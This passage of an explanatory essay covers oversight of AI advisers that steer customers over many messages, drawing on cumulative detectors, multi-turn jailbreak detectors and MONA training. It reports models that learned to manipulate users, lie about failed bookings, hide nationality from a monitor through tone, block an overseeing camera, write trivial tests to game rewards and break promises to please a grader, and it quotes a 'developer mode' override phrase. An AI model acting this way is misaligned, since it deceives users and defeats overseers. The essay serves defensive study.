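The adding-up rule would also miss a trader who buys shares in the last minutes of the day to raise the closing price, because it counts only orders that the trader cancels almost unfilled, and this trader completes every purchase. The cap would probably not help, since a completed order is no longer waiting. An overseer would need to calculate a different total, such as the trader's share of all buying in the last ten minutes, and compare it with any linked position. Reviewing the whole sequence helps only if someone has chosen the right thing to add up, or has examples from which a detector can learn it.

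### Adding up weak signs

Messages are harder to add up than lots, so an overseer first has to give each one a risk score. Suppose every message from the savings assistant scores 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the limit for a single message is 0.5. Every message passes. A cumulative detector subtracts an allowance from each score and adds the rest to a running total. Here the allowance is 0.1, the score of a typical honest message. The total grows by 0.1 with each message and reaches an alarm level of 1.0 at message ten, just before the assistant discloses the withdrawal penalty.

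If sₜ is the score of message t and a is the allowance, the running total is

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − a), starting from G₀ = 0.

Statisticians have used this method, called CUSUM, since the 1950s to detect when a process has changed. *SafeDream* (2026), a system for detecting attacks on chatbots early, applies it to conversations with a different risk scale. The zero in the formula prevents earlier harmless messages from offsetting later risky ones. Without it, twenty harmless messages that each scored 0 would lower the total to −2, and the assistant could then send thirty messages that each scored 0.2 before the alarm sounded.

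Averaging message scores would not work. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves that if every message has the same score, any weighted average equals that score, however long the conversation lasts. Twenty messages that each score 0.2 average 0.2, so they never reach a limit of 0.5.

The result depends heavily on the settings. With an allowance of 0.15, the alarm would sound at message twenty, long after the savings conversation had ended. Lowering the alarm level to 0.5 would make it sound at message five, but would also flag more honest conversations that had a few high scores by chance. The assistant's early messages about inflation may well be as innocent as they look. If the first four score only 0.1 each, the total is 0.8 at the end of the conversation, and the alarm never sounds.

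Cumulative scoring combines weak evidence, so it only works if the individual messages contain some. If the scoring model gives every true and polite message the same 0.1 it gives an honest adviser's messages, the total stays at zero however long the conversation lasts.

### Detectors built for attacks by users

Most detectors that read whole conversations look for users who are trying to get a forbidden answer. Corll's detector searches the user's messages for suspicious phrases, such as "you are now in developer mode", and raises the conversation's score if they keep appearing. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes a small neural network trained on several signals, including how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose, how much the model has revealed about particular people or organisations, and whether its refusals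 are becoming rarer. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to predict whether a conversation will become unsafe in the next three turns.

| Detector | Test conversations | Unsafe conversations caught | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corll | 588 attacks, 10,066 harmless | 90.8% | 1.2% |
| Mishra and colleagues | 120 unsafe, 120 harmless | about 90% | 17.5% |
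| Lin and colleagues | seven kinds of harm | 88.3%, on average 2.4 turns early | 12.3% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the studies used different kinds of harmless conversations. Corll used mostly ordinary chats with ChatGPT. Mishra and colleagues used conversations on the same topics as the attacks, which are much harder to distinguish from the attacks.

All three detectors are less reliable than the table suggests. Corll's missed every attack in two other collections. The users there wrote in innocent-sounding language, so the phrase search found nothing in any message to add up.

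Mishra and colleagues' detector is meant to catch conversations that break a rule as a whole even though every turn scores below the limit. They also tested it on kinds of attack left out of its training. In one, the user gathers harmless-looking facts about a person until they add up to a profile. A version trained without this kind of attack rated every such conversation as less risky than the harmless ones. The harmless conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie, whose names the detector recognised easily, and it had treated recognisable names as a sign of risk.

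Moving from artificial to human-written attacks caused a different problem. One version ranked a human-written attack above a harmless chat about 92% of the time, but it caught only 21% of the attacks at the alarm level the researchers had set using artificial conversations. An overseer would have to reset that level using conversations from the actual service, but few labelled examples of steering assistants exist.

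The false alert rate of Lin and colleagues' detector rose from 5.3% in conversations of up to three turns to 19.3% in those of eight or more. That is a serious weakness for overseeing AI advisers, because steering someone slowly takes a long conversation.

### What carries over to an assistant that steers

The method of adding up scores carries over, as does the need to set alarm levels using realistic conversations, but most of the signals do not. In the savings conversation, the topic never changes, the assistant refuses nothing, and the customer uses no suspicious phrases.

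The signals in *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) could be more helpful. The researchers trained a language model to look for signs of manipulation by the user before it answers, including emotional pressure, appeals to authority and gradual escalation. In attacks, the model found at least one sign in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. It found almost none in harmless conversations. Several of these signs come from research on how people influence each other, so a reviewer could also search an assistant's messages for them. But the reviewer would have to be a separate model, because an assistant that steers its customers is a poor judge of its own messages.

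*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on everyday choices between two options, such as a $420 refund or a $150 travel voucher from an airline. Each model first recommended an option, then was told to promote the other one in instructions the customer could not see. In the airline example, the customer said money was extremely tight. Without the hidden instructions, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. With them, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

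Fourteen of the 15 models followed these hidden goals. Detectors trained on the replies were 79% accurate at detecting whether a reply exploited something the customer had disclosed, compared with 50% for guessing. Language models without this training averaged at most 62%. The trained detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

These detectors read only one reply, so they are a form of action-level review. They work because an assistant that exploits a customer's money troubles has to mention them. The savings assistant puts no such pressure on its customer and would be harder to catch. Even in this study, the detectors had trouble identifying why an assistant was promoting an option. When the assistant was also instructed to hide its goal, a detector ranked a reply with a hidden goal above one without any goal only 53% of the time, barely better than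 chance. Training on several styles of instruction raised this to 84%.

### Why most alerts may be wrong

Suppose 1 sequence in 1,000 is manipulative, and a detector catches every one but also flags 15% of legitimate sequences. Among 100,000 sequences, it correctly flags 100 and wrongly flags 14,985, so only 0.7% of its alerts are right. If a person needs 20 minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes about 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work.

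In general, if a share p of sequences is manipulative, the detector catches a share c of those and flags a share f of the rest, the share of alerts that are correct is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f).

This is why a detector that does well in a study can do badly in use. In Corll's test, 81.5% of the alerts were correct, but attacks made up 5.5% of the conversations. If only 1 conversation in 1,000 were an attack, about 7% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. At that rate, even a detector that caught every attack would have to flag no more than about 1 in 1,000 legitimate conversations for half its alerts to be correct.

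The 15% figure comes from one type of trader, so it would be wrong to apply it to every account on an exchange. But large traders that constantly replace their orders are also the ones whose orders look most like manipulation, and a regulator can't ignore them.

Repeated checking also increases false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of messages would flag about 11% of honest twelve-message conversations if its mistakes were independent. An overseer who judges a detector by its error rate for single messages will therefore underestimate how many honest conversations it interrupts.

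A second, slower check can help. Suppose it confirms 90% of the correct alerts in the first example and only 1% of the false ones. That leaves the overseer with 90 correct alerts and about 150 false ones, so more than a third are correct. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If one detector flags a large trader for cancelling many orders, another may flag the same trader for the same reason. Human reviewers may not settle whether an alert is correct either, as the disputed earlier reviews of Jane Street's trading show.

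The base rate matters less if responding to a false alert does little harm. Mishra and colleagues suggest starting with a warning or a request for clarification, and ending the conversation only if the risk continues. An alert about the savings assistant could trigger a message with the commission and a question about whether the customer might need her money within five years. Including that question unnecessarily in 15% of honest conversations would do little harm, but freezing a large trader's orders in 15% of its sessions would be much worse.

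### Where a sequence begins and ends

An assistant's total depends on when the overseer resets it. If the savings assistant sends its twelve messages over four evenings and the overseer resets the total each night, the total never rises above 0.3. Keeping the total for a year solves that problem but mixes unrelated conversations about savings, holidays and tax, each with its own chance of a false alert.

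An overseer must also decide whose actions to combine. If six trading agents with separate accounts each place one order for 10 lots, all six orders pass a cap of 20 lots per account. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, point out that manipulation spread over several agents can't be detected from any one agent's records. They propose one layer of monitoring that combines all the orders within a firm, and another, run by regulators, that looks for patterns across firms. The paper gives no measurements of how well this design would work.

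Reviewing more accounts together also includes more honest activity. A hundred unrelated agents with five lots each have 500 lots waiting, so applying the 20-lot cap to their total would block nearly everyone. One way to decide which accounts to combine is by who gains. Accounts that pay the same owner, or raise the value of the same linked position, belong in one sequence even if different agents run them.

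By that rule, the relevant sequence for the savings assistant includes its conversations with every customer, since the operator earns the commission on each sale. The results from Jiang and colleagues suggest how much reviewing them together could help. Across nine of their models, 54% of replies promoted the chosen option when the model had an openly worded goal, compared with 14% when it had none. A single promotional reply is therefore ambiguous, but over 20 conversations those rates would produce about 11 such replies with the goal and 3 without it. An overseer would still need a neutral assistant's count for comparison.

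Copies of one model at different companies are harder to group, because they may act alike without sharing an owner. The developer may not see the trades, so only a regulator could compare them. The regulator would also find many innocent coincidences, since pension funds that use the same model may have good reason to buy the same share on the same morning.

### The privacy cost of longer records

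Reviewing a year of conversations requires storing them, and a savings assistant's records could include a customer's debts, illness or plans to leave her husband. Mishra and colleagues' detector also keeps a running map of the people a conversation mentions and what the model has revealed about each. It has to assemble a profile of each person to check whether harmless facts add up to a damaging one.

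In their tests, the language model GPT-4o-mini read full transcripts and perfectly separated the unsafe conversations from the harmless ones. They rule it out as a practical detector because of its cost, its speed and the need to send transcripts to another company. The cost seems a weak objection, since they put it at about $0.0003 a conversation, or around $300 for a million. The need to send private transcripts elsewhere is a better reason, although an operator could avoid it by running a model on its own computers.

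An operator could protect privacy by storing only the running total for each customer and deleting the messages. But then nobody could check whether an alert was justified, and the operator could not explain it to a customer or a regulator. A reasonable compromise would be to keep messages only once the total passes a warning level set below the alert level. In a slow case, this would still lose the early messages, which a reviewer would need to see how the steering began.

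Kurshan and colleagues suggest giving regulators anonymous, combined data for monitoring across firms. One technique, differential privacy, adds random noise so that nobody can work out what a particular firm contributed. The noise that hides one firm's orders may also hide a small manipulation. Combined data are also unlikely to show who held a linked position, so a regulator that found a suspicious pattern would have to request the identified records.

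### Delay, and why single-step checks are still useful

The forecasts by Lin and colleagues added little computing time, an average of 48 milliseconds per turn, or about 1.4% of the time the chatbot took to reply. Waiting for enough evidence takes much longer. Raising the alarm threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cut false alerts from 18.6% to 9.8%, but it also shortened the average warning from 3.3 turns to 2.1 and reduced the share of failures predicted from 91.8% to 85.7%.

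A late warning may be good enough against an attacker, because the system can still withhold the forbidden answer. With steering, if the alarm comes at message ten, the customer has already read nine slanted messages. The system can still tell her about the commission before she buys, but it can't restore the opinion she would have formed without those messages. In a market, an alarm one minute after the close may lead to a fine, but the contract has already paid out at the wrong price.

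Action-level checks act sooner and catch things a running total can miss. Suppose one message contains a false claim and scores 0.6. It breaks the single-message limit of 0.5, but after the allowance it adds only 0.5 to a total that needs to reach 1.0. A firm that replaced its action-level checks with cumulative scoring would let that message through.

Lin and colleagues found that the two kinds of check work better together. The attacks they tested succeeded 71.5% of the time on average with no defence, 45.9% with their forecasts, and 40.4% when a model also checked the remaining replies. Mishra and colleagues likewise designed their detector to run alongside filters for single messages. These results come from attacks by users, but the reason for combining the checks also applies to an assistant that steers its user, since it may lie outright as well as slant its advice.

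An overseer could therefore use gates to block false statements, illegal orders and actions that push a running total past a fixed limit, and keep the slower review of whole sequences for patterns that no single action reveals. A gate needs a rule precise enough to apply instantly, such as a 20-lot cap. A judgement that twelve true messages have steered a customer is too uncertain to justify automatically blocking the next one, but it can justify showing her the commission and asking a person to read the conversation. Approving single steps may also be useful during training, when a developer can still change the system's incentives.

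## Can training remove the incentive to steer over many steps?

Checking a finished assistant's messages one at a time can miss steering, but approving them one at a time during training can help to prevent it. Developers often train AI systems by *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. In the ordinary version, an action gets credit for its own reward and for every reward that follows. If rᵢ is the reward at step i, the credit for that step's action is

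Gᵢ = rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where γ is the weight on later rewards, as in Q-learning.

### How an early message earns credit for a sale

Suppose the savings assistant sends three messages. The first either asks whether the customer might need her money within five years or warns that easy-access rates can fall. A reviewer gives the question 2 points and the warning 1 point. The second message describes the bond and earns 1 point either way. The third links to the application form and earns 10 points if she buys, which happens 30% of the time after the question and 60% of the time after the warning. With γ = 1, the average credit for the first message is:

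| First message | Its own reward | Second message | Sale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Warning | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Training favours the warning, even though the reviewer preferred the question, because the warning makes the customer more likely to buy. Nobody has to tell the assistant that it can change her mind. Training rewards orders that change a price in the same way. In the earlier example of a contract on a closing price, each order for ten shares added £500 to the contract's value, and ordinary reinforcement learning would credit that £500 to the order. The search that produced Mizuta's manipulative trader likewise scored each list of orders by its final profit.

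### Models that learned from their users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on those with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the new version. The model had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the settings at the start. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful behaviour in all four:

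- Users in a therapy-style chat wanted support for habits such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more of them went ahead.
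- Users asked political questions, and the model learned to agree with even extreme views.

The smoking advice most resembles the savings conversation, because the model's reward partly depended on what the user did next. But Williams and colleagues admit that this setting was unrealistic, since users who chose the harmful action had a good experience and then gave better ratings.

In another test in the therapy setting, only a few users were open to manipulation. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the others appropriate advice. At that rate, an overseer who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

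The remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to spot than a false statement.

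These conversations lasted only one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, the process was unstable and the harm didn't increase much. Their results are good evidence that user ratings can teach manipulation, but they don't show that training over longer conversations makes it worse.

A milder version of the problem reached users in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model validate users' doubts and urge impulsive actions, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The company began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and according to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, accompanying changes weakened the main reward signal. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial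 individually, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That could discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But if OpenAI rewarded messages according to how satisfied the user was a month later, it would also reward the model for changing what satisfies the user.

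Replacing users' ratings with a model of human preferences doesn't reliably solve this. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the more disempowering response. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, point out that a model can influence the preference data used to train it, so training can amplify its existing biases. If the model's best-written answers also tend to favour bonds, people who choose the better writing will teach the preference model to favour bonds too. The existing remedies that Hahm and colleagues examined did not fully solve the problem without making responses worse.

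### Stopping credit from flowing backwards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, change how the system receives credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it works as follows:

1. The system takes one action, such as sending a message.
2. It receives any immediate reward for that action.
3. An overseer forecasts how useful the action will be later, without seeing what actually happens. The forecast becomes a second reward.
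4. Training uses the sum of these two rewards to adjust that action. No credit comes back from later steps.

The system therefore learns to choose the action with the highest value of

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The overseer can be a person, a fixed rule or a model trained on human judgements.

Suppose the overseer forecasts that the savings assistant's opening question will be worth 3 points to the customer and the warning 1 point. The question then earns 2 + 3 = 5 points and the warning 1 + 1 = 2. The third message can still earn 10 points for a sale, but none of those points count toward the first message. The assistant learns to ask the question, which prepares for later messages in a way the overseer understands.

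Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments, giving both methods the same reward for each step. The methods differed only in how they assigned credit, so the results also show that rewarding individual steps is not enough if earlier steps still get credit for later rewards.

In a programming experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. The tests earned points for being correct but not for being thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write one easy test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. This model scored well on its own tests but badly on separate, thorough ones. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests and better on the thorough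 ones.

The loan experiment is closer to the savings conversation. The model summarised a loan application, then approved or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers arranged the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

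With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 while its average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to signal nationality through tone. For a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary was favourable when she was Welsh but stressed how little money she had left when she was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

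The remaining experiment was a game on a small grid. The system was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera would then end the game. It could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the published data from one version of this experiment and reported that the system cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and did what the researchers wanted 99.9% of the time.

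These experiments are good evidence that cutting off later credit can prevent a strategy that needs several steps. They are weaker evidence about advisers, because none of them involved a person whose opinion could change, and both language-model tasks had only two steps.

### What MONA gives up

A system trained with MONA has little reason to learn a strategy whose value the overseer can't see. In the loan experiment this was no loss, since the researchers didn't want the points above 0.4. But a trading firm could miss out on a lot of profit. If an agent finds a profitable but honest pattern that nobody at the firm understands, the overseer will give the early trades low forecasts, and the agent may never learn to trade on the pattern.

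Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that beat one of the world's best players partly through a move that experts at first thought was a mistake. MONA would have had trouble learning that move. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they expected developers to be able to find and correct most cheating by other means.

A developer can compromise by giving each action credit for results up to a few steps later. In the grid game, extending that credit over more steps made the system better at getting a box into the hole, but also more likely to block the camera.

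### When step-by-step approval still fails

Ordinary training rewards messages that pass review and lead to a sale, so it selects for series of approved messages that add up to steering. MONA removes that incentive, but a harmful series can still arise by chance, from the overseer's mistakes or from habits that the system learned elsewhere.

If the overseer believes that every warning about easy-access rates helps customers, each warning will get a high forecast and the assistant may send the same twelve messages as before. An overseer may also approve a message because it will help to sell the bond. If the forecasts are the expected points from the sale, the question earns 2 + 3 = 5 and the warning earns 1 + 6 = 7. The assistant then learns the slant again, though the operator's records would at least show who wanted it.

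Paying people to make good forecasts is also expensive. Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the grid game with simple models that predicted whether an action would lead to cheating or to the intended result. In the best run, the system never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. The pilot was small, with at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. As Heath points out, a system that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that the automated overseer was good enough.

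The forecast must not depend on what the action actually causes. Farquhar and colleagues had a separate, unchanging model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The system learned to influence that model through tone, and nationality again affected the decisions. An operator would risk the same problem by training an automated overseer on records of which messages had led to sales.

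MONA also leaves the system with an incentive to win approval for its current message, so it doesn't prevent flattery within a single reply. *MONA three month later*, an update by the same researchers, notes that MONA is similar to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, since people typically rate one response at a time. The therapy conversations in the experiments by Williams and colleagues lasted one turn, so MONA would probably not have helped if the approval had come from the users. An independent reviewer is harder to exploit, because the model usually has no information about that person.

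Letting people see the consequences of advice before they rate it may reduce flattery, and Farquhar and colleagues cite research that does this with simulated outcomes. But they warn that feedback based on outcomes can restore the reward for steering over several steps. They would rather keep the overseer's forecasts and deal with flattery separately, by helping reviewers judge individual messages better.

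Habits that a model already has are harder to rule out. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated training that rewarded only the quality of an action, and a trait that tended to accompany quality still became more common. An assistant that learned to write clearly from sales brochures might become more slanted as reviewers rewarded its clarity. MONA can remove a habit that the overseer scores badly. When Farquhar and colleagues started with a system that always blocked the camera, MONA training stopped it from doing so. But MONA wouldn't correct a slant that the overseer doesn't notice.

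### Rewarding the whole conversation

A developer could instead have a judge read each complete conversation during training and subtract points for steering. This judge can detect that the assistant disclosed the withdrawal penalty late and never asked about the customer's plans. But when a conversation avoids a deduction, training also credits every message in it, so the assistant can learn to steer in ways the judge misses.

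In the three-message example, the honest conversation earned 6 points and the slanted one 8. Suppose the judge subtracts 10 points when it detects steering, and detects it in half of the slanted conversations. Their average falls to 3 points, less than the honest conversation earns. Now suppose the assistant finds a subtler slant that sells the bond 50% of the time and that the judge detects only 5% of the time. It earns an average of 1 + 1 + 5 − 0.5 = 6.5 points, so training favours it over honesty.

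A penalty of 40 points would lower that average to 5 and make honesty the better choice, as long as the judge never penalised honest conversations. If the judge also wrongly flagged 5% of honest conversations, both averages would fall by the same amount, so no penalty of any size would make honesty the better choice.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to please their *grader*, the automated process that scores their answers. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced programming tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

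| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward. This method resembles moving the savings assistant's commission from one product to another, but it changes the model's beliefs through training instead of instructions, so the model is less likely to recognise the change as a test. In another experiment, Højmark and colleagues measured how far models' programming style followed the grader's supposed preferences. Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised this effect from 33 to 86 percentage points.

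The o3 versions came from a training run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released. But the trend is a serious problem for anyone who trains an assistant against a judge. An honest assistant and one that merely pleases the judge can earn the same reward, and when they do, training doesn't favor the honest one. The mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely, since pleasing the grader is useful in all of them.

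MONA's overseer is also a grader, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare step-by-step approval with scores for whole tasks, so their results don't show that MONA would avoid the problem. MONA's narrower advantage is that training gives the assistant no credit for using one message to make a later one more persuasive to the overseer.

A developer can still use a judge of whole conversations without training against it. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, because the behaviour that survives is harder to detect. If a judge kept out of training finds steering, the developer can look for the reward that caused it instead of penalising the flagged conversations. Even under ordinary reinforcement learning, removing the 10 points for a sale in the three-message example leaves the question with 3 points and the warning with 2, though the operator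 would probably sell fewer bonds.
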